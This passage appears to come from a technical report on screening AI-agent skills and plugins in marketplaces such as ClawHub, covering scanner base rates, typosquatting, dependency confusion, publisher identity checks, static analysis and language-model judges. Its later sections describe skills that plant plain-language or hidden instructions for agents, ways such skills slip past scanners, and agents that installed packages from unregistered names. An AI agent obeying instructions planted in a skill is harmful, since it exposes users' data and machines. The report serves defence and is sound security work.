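| 0.3% (ClawHub's judge) | 13% | 75% |
| 3.3% (Pandey and colleagues) | 62% | 97% |
| 12% (Koi) | 87% | 99% |

On a test set in which half the skills are malicious, 98 per cent of the scanner's alarms would be right even at the higher false-positive rate. Vendors' test results can therefore be accurate and still mislead an operator whose catalogue is almost entirely harmless. Interpreting alarms without considering how rare malicious items are is the base-rate fallacy, which security teams met long before agent plugins existed. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that false-positive rates in network traffic monitoring fell only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data grew by much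 more.

The calculation makes the stricter setting look better than it is, because it assumes detection stays at 97 per cent. In practice, a scanner set to require more evidence also misses more malicious skills. If detection fell to 60 per cent at the 0.1 per cent setting, about 65 per cent of alarms would still be correct, but 82 malicious skills would get through instead of six.

### What scanners do in practice

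Real scanners have done worse on real plugins than the example. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (November 2026) describe scanning everything loaded by the agents at their organisation, Workloft, along with some catalogue skills they had not installed. They ran SkillSpector with its language model switched off, so only its fixed rules applied. It raised 276 high or critical findings in 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, and they read every finding.

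None of SkillSpector's 276 findings was malicious. Of the seven accurate ones, three pointed to agent settings that Workloft deliberately keeps broad, and four to older skills that handled credentials in a way Workloft had since abandoned. The other 269 were false positives. SkillSpector flagged documentation, test files, uninstall instructions, and skills that quoted a typical attack to warn the agent against it. It also flagged Workloft's own security hooks because they contained the patterns they were built to block.

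Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills they had made. A gate that blocked any skill with a high or critical finding caught nine. SkillSpector's default verdict, which depends on an overall risk score, would have passed four, so Alfred and Bob recommend acting on individual findings rather than the score.

The same gate would have stopped 41 of the 107 harmless units, a false-positive rate of 38 per cent. On ClawHub's catalogue, a gate with those rates would produce about 185 true alarms and almost 25,800 false ones, so only one alarm in 140 would be true. The projection is rough, because Workloft's collection is small and the ten planted skills may be easier or harder to spot than real malicious ones. The gate is still practical for Workloft, where reading 41 flagged units takes a day at most and a block only sends a unit to a person for review.

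An honest publisher's records show a similar pattern. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research agents and includes its published scan results. Eleven of the skills had at least one critical finding. Eight of those eleven matched a systematic false positive that the maintainers had already documented, in which a skill is flagged for reading its own access key to call its own service. The maintainers had confirmed another finding as genuine and fixed the problem.

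ClawHub's data allow the same check at full scale. Koc and colleagues recorded 5,225 skills that VirusTotal had flagged as suspicious or malicious. ClawHub's judge gave a malicious verdict to 150 of these, or 2.9 per cent. It gave the same verdict to 0.6 per cent of the skills flagged by the static analysis tool, and to 0.04 per cent of those flagged by SkillSpector, which flags risky powers as well as malice. The judge receives the scanners' results before it decides, so these are not independent tests, but they show why ClawHub does not block a skill on any one scanner's alarm.

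Good results on small samples should not reassure an operator much. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors raised no false alarms on the 100 most-used skills from skills.sh. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which would mean around 2,000 false alarms on ClawHub. They also report that the detectors caught 90 to 100 per cent of confirmed malicious skills, but they had found those skills by reviewing what their scanner flagged, so the test excluded any malicious skill that the scanner missed entirely.

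### Different thresholds for blocking, warning and review

An automatic block needs the strictest threshold because nobody checks it before it hurts a publisher. At ClawHub's base rate, a scanner with a 2 per cent false-positive rate would block almost seven harmless skills for each malicious one. At 0.1 per cent, it would block one harmless skill for every three malicious ones, which is still a lot for an unreviewed decision. Marketplaces should reserve automatic blocks for evidence that honest plugins almost never show, such as a file that matches known malware or a link to a campaign that people have confirmed.

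A score just above the blocking threshold is weak evidence for blocking a plugin. Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills and got the same verdict for 84 per cent of them. Most of the changes were among skills that already looked suspect and scored near a threshold. They let a new scan raise a skill's severity automatically, unless the increase rested only on a pattern known to produce false positives, but they required a person to review every reduction. That rule protects users, but a marketplace that copies it can expect false positives to pile up unless it has enough reviewers to clear them.

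For human review, the threshold depends on how many reviewers are available. If a marketplace receives 3,000 submissions a day and each review takes five minutes, a false-positive rate of 38 per cent would produce more than 1,100 false alarms and over 90 hours of work each day. A rate of 2 per cent would produce about 60 false alarms, or five hours of work, along with about nine true ones. At 0.1 per cent, the false alarms would take 15 minutes. An operator with one full-time reviewer could handle the 2 per cent setting and catch more malware than a strict automatic block would.

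*One Detector Fits All* (2025) shows the same trade-off with a real scanner for Python packages. For the maintainers of PyPI, who must watch a whole registry, the researchers held the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent, which gave about 2.5 true and 2.2 false alerts a day. For a software company that used 584 packages, they accepted a rate of 10 per cent to detect 90 per cent of malicious packages. The company still got only 1.24 false alerts a day because it had so few packages to check. An employer that vets plugins for its own staff can likewise use a far more sensitive setting than the marketplace can.

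A cheap second check can make a sensitive threshold practical. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about $24 comparing 3,000 skills with GitHub projects, and the comparison cleared nearly all of them. It cannot replace a reviewer, since some skills have no public project behind them and a tidy project does not prove good intent. But a marketplace could use it to choose which flagged skills a person reads first.

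Warnings can tolerate more false positives than blocking can, because the user still decides whether to install. But a warning that appears on a large part of the catalogue is weak evidence of malice. ClawHub's judge rated 25,504 skills suspicious. Even if that group included 200 malicious skills that the judge had failed to identify as malicious, fewer than one in a hundred warnings would point to malware, and a user who ignored them would nearly always be right. A warning that states what a plugin can do, such as read saved passwords and send data out, is accurate whether or not the publisher means harm. ClawHub's separate risk level is a step toward this kind of warning.

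Operators can also use different base rates for different parts of the catalogue. The malicious skills of February came in batches from a handful of accounts, and many had nearly identical names. If a marketplace can identify a group of submissions in which 12 per cent are malicious, 87 per cent of the same scanner's alarms in that group would be correct, compared with 13 per cent across ClawHub.

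## Checking who publishes and under what name

A marketplace knows a submission's name and the account behind it before any scanner opens the package. On ClawHub in early 2026, those two facts would have singled out most of the known malicious skills. Name checks flag submissions that a person could mistake for something else, and identity checks test whether the publisher has any right to the name, but neither can establish whether a plugin is safe.

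### Typosquatting from 2016 to ClawHub

Typosquatting works because an installer fetches whatever package matches the name it receives. Nikolai Tschacher, then a student at the University of Hamburg, tested how often people get names wrong. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, he uploaded packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems with names very similar to those of 214 popular packages. An algorithm generated 166 of the names. Nesbitt (2025), in *Typosquatting in package managers*, reports that Tschacher's code ran on more than 17,000 computers, half the time with administrator rights. Edge (2016) noted at the time, in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, that package managers often need such rights.

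Nesbitt has since collected 143 confirmed typosquats from several registries, all with a target he could identify. Some drop, double or swap a letter in the target's name. Others substitute a similar-looking character, move a hyphen, reverse two words or add a plausible ending such as "-utils". In 2017 a package named "crossenv" imitated the popular build tool "cross-env", and more than 700 hosts downloaded it before anyone caught it.

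Of the 29 skills that Koi found imitating ClawHub's own software, a few doubled a letter in the marketplace's name, but most used the cruder method of adding a random suffix. One was named "clawhub", which suggests that the marketplace had not reserved its own name. Any operator can reserve its marketplace's name before launch.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 28 "auto-updater" skills, all from one account and identical in name except for a random ending. The same account published 354 of the 386 skills in OpenSourceMalware's count, and users downloaded its skills almost 7,000 times. The count of 386 is slightly too high because it includes at least one skill that OpenSourceMalware marked as not malicious. "Auto-updater" describes a function and imitates no brand, so comparing the names with popular ones would have missed all 28. To catch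 them, ClawHub would have had to compare the submissions with one another.

A limit on submissions would also have slowed the campaign. Under Anthropic's cap of ten submissions in 24 hours, one account would have needed 36 days to submit 354 skills. The cap would slow honest publishers too. The maintainers of the 163-skill science library would need 17 days if they submitted each skill separately. An operator can avoid slowing them by applying the cap only to new accounts, or only to names that differ by a meaningless ending.

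### How a name check works

Most name checks are based on edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into another. The checker first converts names to a standard form, for example by ignoring capitals and treating hyphens and underscores alike. It then measures the distance from each new name to every popular one, and flags the new name if it is within a set distance of a popular name from a different publisher.

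Suppose a marketplace has a popular plugin named "notes" and flags anything within two edits of it.

| Submitted name | Edits from "notes" | Flagged? | Likely publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| notess | 1 | Yes | An imitator, or someone who made a slip |
| noets | 2 | Yes | An imitator |
| nodes | 1 | Yes | The honest author of a diagram tool |
| votes | 1 | Yes | The honest author of a polling tool |
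| notes-official | 9 | No | Possibly an imitator |

The check flags two honest plugins and misses "notes-official", the name most likely to deceive a careful reader. Raising the limit to nine edits would catch it, but would also flag every other five-letter name in the catalogue, since at most five replacements turn any five-letter word into any other. Short names are the worst case even at a limit of one edit. There are 281 strings of lower-case letters exactly one edit from "notes", and although most are gibberish, honest publishers want the ones that are real words.

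PyPI's community considered a rule of this kind, nicknamed "social distancing". According to Nesbitt, an analysis of 40 past typosquats found that 18 were within two edits of their targets, so the rule would have missed the other 22. It would also have blocked "request" because "requests" exists, and Nesbitt expects such blocks to annoy legitimate authors.

Name checks are more precise when they also consider popularity. Nesbitt describes SpellBound, a research tool from 2020 that flags a package only if its name resembles a popular one and its own download figures look suspicious. It had a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent and caught a real typosquat on npm during the test. Applied to plugins, this method would probably flag honest new plugins more often than established ones, because every new plugin starts with few downloads.

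Some look-alike names help users. In 2011 Will Leinweber registered "bundle" on RubyGems, one letter short of the popular tool "bundler". His package does nothing except install bundler, and users have downloaded it eight million times. A marketplace can help in the same way by reserving the obvious misspellings of its most popular plugins and redirecting users to the real ones.

Publisher namespaces, in which every plugin name begins with its publisher's name, prevent some typosquatting without any scoring. Tschacher's thesis recommended them, using Packagist, the PHP registry, as its example. *Typo Squatting and Packagist* (Boggiano, 2016) relays the argument that a user who misspells only the package's half of the name finds nothing, because no stranger can publish in that namespace. A user who misspells the publisher's half can still reach an imitator, so a marketplace with namespaces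 should run its edit-distance check on publisher names.

### Brand impersonation

Many malicious skills in the February campaign used correctly spelled brand names. Koi listed 17 skills that were advertised as working with Google Workspace, as well as variants of Yahoo Finance. Edit distance doesn't catch these, so a brand check searches the whole listing, including the title, description and icon, for protected names and then determines whether the publisher is connected to the brand's owner.

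Honest publishers often trip this check. Someone who writes a skill for sorting Gmail messages has to use the word "Gmail" to explain what it does. The useful distinction is between a plugin *for* a product and a plugin *by* the company that makes it. Software can easily find a brand name, but the suggestion that the company made the plugin may come from the description's tone or a copied logo. When a plugin matches a brand name, it is therefore better to ask the publisher to prove the connection or add the word "unofficial" than to block the plugin automatically.

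OpenClaw rejects topic labels such as "official", "verified" and "trusted" on ClawHub skills, even if the publisher changes the capitals or spacing. This rule covers only topics. Elsewhere, ClawHub relies on signed-in users to report impersonation and bad-faith registrations.

A rightful owner who finds a name already taken can open a public claim, and ClawHub's staff may then transfer, rename or hide the listing. The owner must offer proof that is safe to post in public, which is easier for a company with a website and project history than for a hobbyist whose project exists only under a nickname.

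A listing's links can also make it look more trustworthy than it is. In May 2026 an attacker on npm filled in the fields for source code, documentation and bug reports with invented addresses that looked like a large company's internal systems, according to Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026). A scanner that checks only whether these fields are filled in would count them in the package's favour. The operator has to confirm that the repository exists and that its owner acknowledges the package. The official MCP Registry similarly verifies ownership of the package that a listing points to. Rust packages, for instance, must include a matching marker in their visible documentation.

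### Dependency confusion

Dependency confusion uses a package's exact name, not a misspelling. A stranger publishes a package in the public registry under the same name as one in an organisation's private registry, and the organisation's installer fetches the stranger's.

The security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the technique in February 2021. He had used it to run his own code inside more than 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and PayPal, according to TechBeacon's *Lesson from supply chain attacks*. They paid him over $130,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws (Willison, 2021). Within a week of the disclosure, other people had published more than 275 copies of his test packages on npm, targeting the names of companies' private packages.

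Suppose a company keeps "report-tools" version 2 in its private registry, and a stranger publishes "report-tools" version 50 on the public one. Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, sets out how Python installers usually choose:

1. The installer lists every file with that name in every registry it knows.
2. It discards files that do not match a recorded fingerprint, if the project has recorded any.
3. It discards files that do not suit the computer.
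4. It picks the best of the rest, wherever they came from.

"Best" generally means the highest version number, so the company gets version 50. Stufft traces the problem to package names that don't specify a registry. The installer treats "report-tools" in the private registry and "report-tools" in the public one as the same package, though they are different. In December 2022 an attacker exploited this against users of PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit. PyTorch kept a package named "torchtriton" in its own registry and had not claimed the name on PyPI.

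Installers cannot just refuse to combine registries, because some projects spread one package across several, for example to offer versions for different graphics chips. Stufft proposed that registries declare when two packages with the same name belong together, and that installers otherwise stop with an error. The Python community provisionally accepted the idea in 2023 but required working versions in PyPI, a second registry and pip, the standard installer. Nobody met those conditions, and after three years the community rejected the proposal. The defence therefore still depends on how each user sets up their tools.

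Several settings would protect the company in the example:

| Setting | Effect on "report-tools" | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped name | The package becomes "@company/report-tools", and only the owner of "@company" can publish under it | A stranger can register "@company" publicly if the company has not |
| Fixed registry for the project or package | The installer asks only the private registry | A private registry may itself fetch or merge public packages |
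| Stopping at the first registry that has the name | The installer finds version 2 and looks no further | If someone deletes the private package, the search moves on to the public registry |
| Lockfile with fingerprints | The installer rejects any file whose fingerprint differs from the recorded one | Someone may record the stranger's fingerprint when updating the file |

GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommends combining the first two settings and registering the scope on public npm even if the company never publishes there. A badly configured computer then gets an error instead of a stranger's code, provided that nobody ignores the error. Astral's *Package indexes* describes the third approach, the default in its Python installer, uv. SLSA (2024), a framework for securing software supply chains, warns that every lockfile update must be checked against a list of approved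 fingerprints for internal packages. It also describes the common workaround of reserving private names in the public registry as fragile, because someone has to keep the two lists of names in sync.

npm's *Threats and Mitigations* states that npm can detect and block typosquats but cannot detect dependency confusion. npm has access to the public names that typosquats resemble, but not to private package names, which exist only inside companies.

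A May 2026 case from Microsoft shows why companies need to secure their internal scopes on public npm too. Over two days, an attacker used three accounts to publish 45 packages under nine scopes that mirrored companies' internal ones. The attacker could use those scopes because the companies had not secured them on public npm. Some packages had implausibly high version numbers. When installed, the packages collected details of the computer, which Microsoft took to be preparation for later attacks. npm removed the packages and accounts after Microsoft reported them.

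### Where plugins face the same ambiguity

Researchers have documented imitation names and false prerequisites on ClawHub. Dependency confusion could also spread to agent plugins, but the known incidents so far come from npm and PyPI.

A skill can instruct the agent to install a package by name. The user's settings determine which package is installed, so the same instruction may fetch a company's own package on an office computer and a stranger's package at home. A scanner that reads only the skill's files does not check the package's code. An operator can require publishers to state the registry and exact version of anything their plugin installs, and can hold a submission if the name does not exist in that registry. Skills that were written for colleagues and refer to a private package will fail this check, which is fair in a public catalogue.

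Two marketplaces, or two publishers in one marketplace, can also offer plugins with the same name. ClawHub lists code packages separately from skills and requires a package's scope, such as "@owner", to match the account that publishes it. Different publishers may use the same internal identifier, but users must give the full scoped name to install a community package, while recognised short names lead to OpenClaw's official one. No comparable rule applies across marketplaces by default. Claude Code users can add catalogues run by strangers, so a request to "install the notes plugin" may match more than one plugin. An agent could remove the doubt by recording the marketplace and publisher along with the plugin's name and showing all three before installing.

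MCP servers add a third layer, because the MCP Registry verifies a server's name but each server's publisher names the tools on it. If a user connects two servers that both offer "send_message", the agent has to choose between them by their descriptions, which the publishers also wrote. Software that connects an agent to servers can prevent the mix-up by attaching the server's name to each tool and applying a user's approval only to that tool on that server.

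Domain-based server names offer some protection against dependency confusion. The official registry does not accept private servers and, as StackOne notes, directs companies to run their own registries. If a company names its internal servers after its own web domain, a stranger would need control of that domain to publish a server with the same name in the official registry.

### Names that do not exist yet

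Language models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. If a model repeats an invented name often enough, an attacker can register it and wait for people to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. At least 5.2 per cent of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. When they repeated a set of prompts ten times, 43 per cent of the invented names appeared every time. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

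TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 on a later experiment that tested what happens when agents act on bad names. Researchers examined 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 organisations and large technology companies, and collected 8,265 files of the kind that websites now publish to help AI agents read them. On 120 domains, about one in fifty, these files pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered.

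The researchers registered some of these names and published packages that only reported back when installed. A Fortune 500 company's systems made contact within an hour, and a few dozen more contacts followed. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes all installed the packages. The "suspicious code" in TechRadar's headline was therefore the researchers' own.

Typing errors, renamed products and abandoned packages also leave unclaimed names, and TechRadar does not separate the causes, so the figure of 120 domains does not measure how often models invent names. The cause hardly matters for a marketplace. A SKILL.md file is also documentation that an agent follows, and an honest publisher's skill can contain an unclaimed name. The researchers examined company websites, so the share of skills with this problem is unknown.

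A scanner that searches for known malware won't flag an unregistered package or domain name, because there is nothing there to inspect. An operator can catch these names by looking up every package and domain name in a submission and holding the plugin if any is unregistered. The operator must repeat the lookup after publication, since a registration can lapse. An honest publisher can usually fix the problem easily by correcting a spelling or deleting an old line.

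### What publishers must prove about themselves

Identity requirements range from almost nothing to a check of legal documents. Stricter requirements make it harder to use many accounts, but they also turn away some people who mean no harm.

| Rule | Example | What the publisher must show | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open account | npm | A registered account | Almost none |
| Minimum account age | ClawHub | A GitHub account of sufficient age | A wait of up to two weeks |
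| Control of a name | MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or a web domain | Minutes for GitHub; a domain and some technical work for a brand name |
| Legal identity | OpenAI's directory, Google Play | Who they are, as an individual or a business | Paperwork and the loss of anonymity |

Guides to ClawHub give its minimum account age as either one week or 14 days. Any such limit mainly slows people who need a new account quickly, including those who return after a ban. It doesn't stop attackers from using accounts they prepared earlier. The operator whom Microsoft tracked on npm had been publishing there since April 2024, at first openly as a bug-bounty tester probing for dependency confusion, and published the malicious versions two years later. A 14-day rule would have allowed that account and delayed only a second one, which had no publishing history.

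The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry ties each server's name to an account or web domain the publisher controls. A publisher who signs in through GitHub can use only names that begin with their GitHub username or with the name of an organisation whose account they own. The registry used to let ordinary members use the organisation's name as well, but stopped because any member could have published servers under it or overwritten existing ones. A publisher who wants a name based on a web domain must place a cryptographic key in the domain's records or on its website.

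Honest publishers have had trouble with these rules. The registry is still in preview, and even an organisation's owner cannot currently publish under its name through the interactive GitHub login. Owners have to use an automated build service or create a special access token instead. Verification through a website can fail if the site's bot protection blocks the registry's request. StackOne, a company that sells integrations for agents, estimates that the domain method takes only a few more minutes than the GitHub one. It advises publishers to choose a method before they write any code, because the choice fixes how they must sign in for the life of the server.

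Control of a domain links every server with that prefix to the same party, but it doesn't show that the party is honest. Anyone can buy a domain that resembles a well-known one, so a marketplace that displays verified domains should run the same look-alike checks on them as on plugin names.

Google's developer verification goes further by establishing a person's or company's legal identity. Honest publishers resisted Google's plan to extend it to apps distributed outside Google Play. F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source Android apps, warned in September 2025 that the requirement would end the project in its existing form, because it could not make its apps' developers register with Google. The lighter account for students and hobbyists addresses part of that complaint, but not the objection of developers who want no registration at all.

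Little evidence shows that identity checks keep attackers out. Google bans far fewer developers than it did in 2023 and credits verification among other measures, but nobody outside the company can separate the effect of verification from the rest. Apple refused more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025 and still closed 193,000 accounts over fraud concerns.

A marketplace can apply different identity checks to different plugins. It can let a newcomer publish "birdwatching-notes" from an ordinary account but require a verified domain for a plugin that claims to come from a bank. The stricter check would then apply to an impersonator's first submission without affecting most honest newcomers.

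## Reading the package: signatures, static analysis and language-model judges

Once a submission clears the checks on its name and publisher, the marketplace scans its files. Scanners that read a package without running it use malware signatures, static analysis or a language model, and each method looks for different evidence. OpenClaw's example of a log-summarising skill whose script secretly sends the logs elsewhere helps show what each one can find.

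### Signatures and reputation

A signature is a pattern taken from known malware. The simplest is a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical fingerprints, so a scanner can recognise a copy of a known malicious file, but changing a single character produces a new fingerprint. Antivirus engines therefore also search for characteristic fragments that tend to survive small changes. Reputation checks compare the web addresses in a package with records of servers that criminals have used.

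A signature match is strong evidence of malware because legitimate files rarely contain known malicious code, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that a file is safe. In October 2026 VirusTotal described a Mac password stealer that only 6 of 76 antivirus engines detected. The script in the log-summarising skill would probably match no known signature, since its publisher wrote it for that one skill.

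Signatures also do little against skills that do harm through written instructions. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, of which VirusTotal classed 6,637 (18.5 per cent) as malicious. Of those, 62 per cent contained no malicious code, only plain-language instructions to the agent. The 18.5 per cent figure is not an estimate of the malicious share in any marketplace, because the sample depends on what people and companies chose to submit.

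### Static analysis

Static analysis looks for risky behaviour, so it can flag malware that nobody has seen before. The crudest version searches the text for patterns, such as the names of functions that run other programs. A text search matches both a command and a warning about that command, which caused some of the false positives that Alfred and Bob found. Keywords are even less useful for prose, since Koc and colleagues found that about four in five skills on ClawHub mention operations on sensitive data or something similar.

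A more careful scanner first parses a script into its grammatical structure, which distinguishes a real function call from the same word in a comment. It can then trace data from one variable to the next, from the points where sensitive data enters the script, such as opening a file, to the points where data leaves, such as a network request. In the log-summarising skill, the script opens the log, stores its contents and passes them to a function that contacts a web address, so the scanner reports that file contents reach the network.

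That finding is correct, but an honest skill that backs up logs to a company's own server would produce the same one. Data-flow analysis shows what code does, but not whether the user wanted it. It also needs code to analyse, and most skills on ClawHub have none.

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the public guide to the scanner, listed 64 patterns in 16 categories in May 2026. They cover malware signatures, code and data flow, and instructions that override an agent's safety rules or claim more authority than the task needs. The scanner also checks the software a skill depends on against a public database of known vulnerabilities. It adds points for each finding, with more for severe ones, so a single serious finding may not be enough for a "do not install" result. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* sets a stricter rule, under which publishers should hold any release with a high or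 critical finding until someone fixes or formally accepts the finding.

ClawHub's static analysis tool most often reported dangerous ways of running commands (1,428 skills), access to credentials stored in the computer's settings (1,298) and what looked like a password or key left in the files (1,219). A publisher who leaves a key in a public package mainly endangers their own account. Findings that the tool classifies as malicious were much rarer, and included cryptocurrency mining in 29 skills and abusive browser automation in ten.

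### Language-model judges

OpenClaw describes the main question for ClawHub's language-model judge, ClawScan, as one of coherence: whether the name, summary, requested authority and contents fit what users would reasonably expect. For the log-summarising skill, a judge would work roughly as follows:

1. It takes the publisher's summary, which promises a digest of the user's logs.
2. It lists what the instructions and the script do, including sending the logs to an outside address.
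3. It compares the two lists and finds that nothing in the summary would lead a user to expect the transfer.
4. It reports the mismatch with a severity rating and the relevant passage, and this counts towards the verdict.

Comparing what a skill does with what it promises lets a judge treat the same action differently in different skills. A skill that summarises email and posts the result to a channel the user chose sends private data out, but it does what it promised. SkillSpector reported possible data theft in 1,196 skills that ClawScan rated clean and in 996 that it rated suspicious, so that warning alone is a poor predictor of the verdict. Warnings about dangerous code execution were a better predictor, appearing for 302 clean skills and 1,327 suspicious ones. A skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files received SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated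 it clean because the publisher was open about what the skill did.

Judges also catch publishers who overstate what their software does. ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) records a March verdict of "suspicious" on a security-checking skill. The skill's documentation advertised VirusTotal scans and asked for an access key, but its code only ran local checks and exempted itself from them. In another audit, ClawHub flagged a skill that stated it would never execute code from the skills it examined, but then told the agent to run a script.

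When a scanner finds that a skill's behaviour doesn't match its description, an honest publisher can correct the description or remove the behaviour, as NVIDIA recommends. SkillSpector's most common category of finding, in 9,641 ClawHub skills, is permissions that are missing, too broad or at odds with what the code does. Publishers who respond by declaring permissions accurately give users better information. A dishonest publisher can also write a complete and consistent description, so consistency becomes weaker evidence of honesty as more publishers learn what the language-model judge looks for.

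Code Insight, the language-model tool that writes VirusTotal's summaries of skills, relies less on the description. According to VirusTotal (2026), it is meant to report what a skill does, regardless of how it is described, and it covers SKILL.md and any scripts and resources that file refers to.

### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues released data on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal, static analysis or SkillSpector flagged 35,600 of them, just over half. Of the flagged skills, 29,153 (81.9 per cent) had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had flags from all three, or 0.69 per cent of all the skills in the data.

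Koc and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged. The overlap was 10.4 per cent for SkillSpector and static analysis, 9.4 per cent for SkillSpector and VirusTotal, and 6.5 per cent for VirusTotal and static analysis. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was no higher than 0.082 for any pair, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

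The scanners disagree partly because they flagged very different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged 32,856, static analysis 4,434 and VirusTotal 5,225. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, their overlap would have been only 13.5 per cent. It flagged 79 per cent of the skills that static analysis flagged. Comparing VirusTotal with static analysis is fairer because they flagged similar numbers. They agreed on 586 skills, against about 343 expected by chance, so they look for largely different things.

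The next table shows the share of skills with each ClawScan verdict that each scanner had flagged.

| ClawScan verdict | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (41,743 skills) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious (25,504) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious (206) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The bottom row does not support the conclusion that VirusTotal catches most malware or that SkillSpector misses nearly all of it. SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills. It flagged the other 14, with an average score of 82 out of 100. Fewer than 2 per cent of skills outside the malicious group lacked a result, so something specific to that group caused the gap. ClawHub may have skipped skills it had already blocked, but Koc and colleagues do not establish the cause.

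VirusTotal's 72.8 per cent is hard to interpret because ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before it produced its verdicts, so the two could agree even where VirusTotal was wrong. Any malicious skill that both missed is counted as clean or suspicious, so it does not lower VirusTotal's score.

ClawScan's verdicts did not simply follow VirusTotal's, though. It rated 1,847 of VirusTotal's 5,225 flagged skills clean, and it rated 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged, based on evidence such as their origin and moderation history. SkillSpector's agreement with ClawScan's suspicious verdicts is no more independent, since both tools use language models and may share biases. People have confirmed that some skills in the dataset are malicious, but Koc and colleagues have not released those labels, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the malware each scanner detects.

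An operator that drops a scanner would lose the flags that only that scanner raises. VirusTotal alone flagged 1,821 skills and static analysis alone flagged 805. Requiring all three scanners to agree would have left only 468 skills to act on. In September OpenClaw described VirusTotal's results as supporting evidence that did not replace ClawHub's own analysis, and it has since dropped VirusTotal from its guide without giving a reason. An operator that stops using antivirus results needs another way to recognise known malware, because a judge that assesses coherence is not designed for that.

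### Files that no scanner read

The five malicious skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub got through for different reasons. One claimed to connect the agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify but delivered Atomic Stealer, the malware from the February campaign. Its documentation file exceeded the size limit of many scanners, which often skip oversized files instead of reporting a problem. VirusTotal's result was clean. JFrog had described the skill publicly in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

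The skill used a server that researchers had already linked to earlier attacks, so a reputation check would probably have caught it if a scanner had read the file. The mistake was to treat an unscanned file as if it had been scanned and found clean. Across the public skills in the ClawHub data, VirusTotal had no result for 1,580 and an outdated one for another 233.

The defence is to fail any file the scanners cannot read. Each scanner should report which files it examined in full, and the marketplace should hold any package with a file missing from that list. The upload limit should be no higher than the lowest limit among the scanners, so that nobody can submit a file that one of them will skip. OpenClaw now withholds a release if its checks time out or keep failing, but that rule helps only if skipped files count as failures.

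Restricting file types also reduces what scanners miss. NVIDIA lists text in images and compiled or encrypted code among the things SkillSpector cannot analyse. A.I.G, the Tencent scanner that ClawHub also uses, cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem. Python often creates these files automatically, so an honest publisher may include some by accident, but can delete them and resubmit.

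An allowlist of readable file types would affect few publishers, because most skills on ClawHub contain only a SKILL.md file. Publishers who need to include images or compiled programs could go through human review. Marketplaces should also match their catalogues against public reports of malicious plugins. Doing so would have removed the oversized skill two months earlier.

### Text that scanners read but did not recognise

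Unit 42 found ClawHavoc's false prerequisite in two skills that posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. Until mid-May, ClawHub's audit passed one and had no verdict on the other.

Nothing in either package matched the earlier malware. The attackers used a new server and a different password stealer, and the harmful instructions were on an outside page that the skill linked to. The lure was still a skill that would not work until the user followed instructions from an unrelated website. Marketplaces should use known campaigns to write rules that detect this kind of lure, as well as to compile lists of files and addresses. Legitimate skills have prerequisites too, so a match should send the skill to a reviewer instead of blocking it. The reviewer can check whether the required software comes from its maker or a recognised registry.

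Some publishers also hide text from human reviewers. In its October study, VirusTotal found that 90 of 6,637 malicious skills (1.4 per cent) contained instructions that the agent would read but a person viewing the page would probably miss. The count is a lower bound, because it includes only skills in which the instruction VirusTotal flagged was itself hidden. In most of the other malicious skills, a reviewer who opened the files could have seen the harmful instruction or code, even if the publisher had made it look routine.

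VirusTotal advises reviewers to read the raw file to the end. It also advises marketplaces to standardize text before any scanner processes it, by removing invisible characters and collapsing long blank stretches. Some writing systems and emoji need invisible characters, so the marketplace should clean a copy for scanning and leave the publisher's file unchanged. A large difference between the cleaned text and what a reader sees is itself a reason to hold the skill.

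Another gap is text in languages other than English, where NVIDIA warns that SkillSpector may miss patterns. Koc and colleagues describe ClawHub's catalogue as mostly English. An operator can measure this weakness by translating known malicious skills and comparing detection rates across languages. Until the rates are similar, it can send skills in poorly covered languages to reviewers who read those languages.

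### Judges that accept the publisher's explanation

A language-model judge can read a harmful instruction and still classify it as acceptable. The clearest evidence comes from a detector described in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026). The detector uses attention, the mechanism that weighs how much each piece of text should influence a language model's output. Its design assumes that an agent will follow a planted instruction only if the instruction draws the agent's attention. The detector splits a skill into passages, uses a small model to rank them by the attention they receive, and sends the highest-ranked passages to a stronger model, which judges whether any are malicious.

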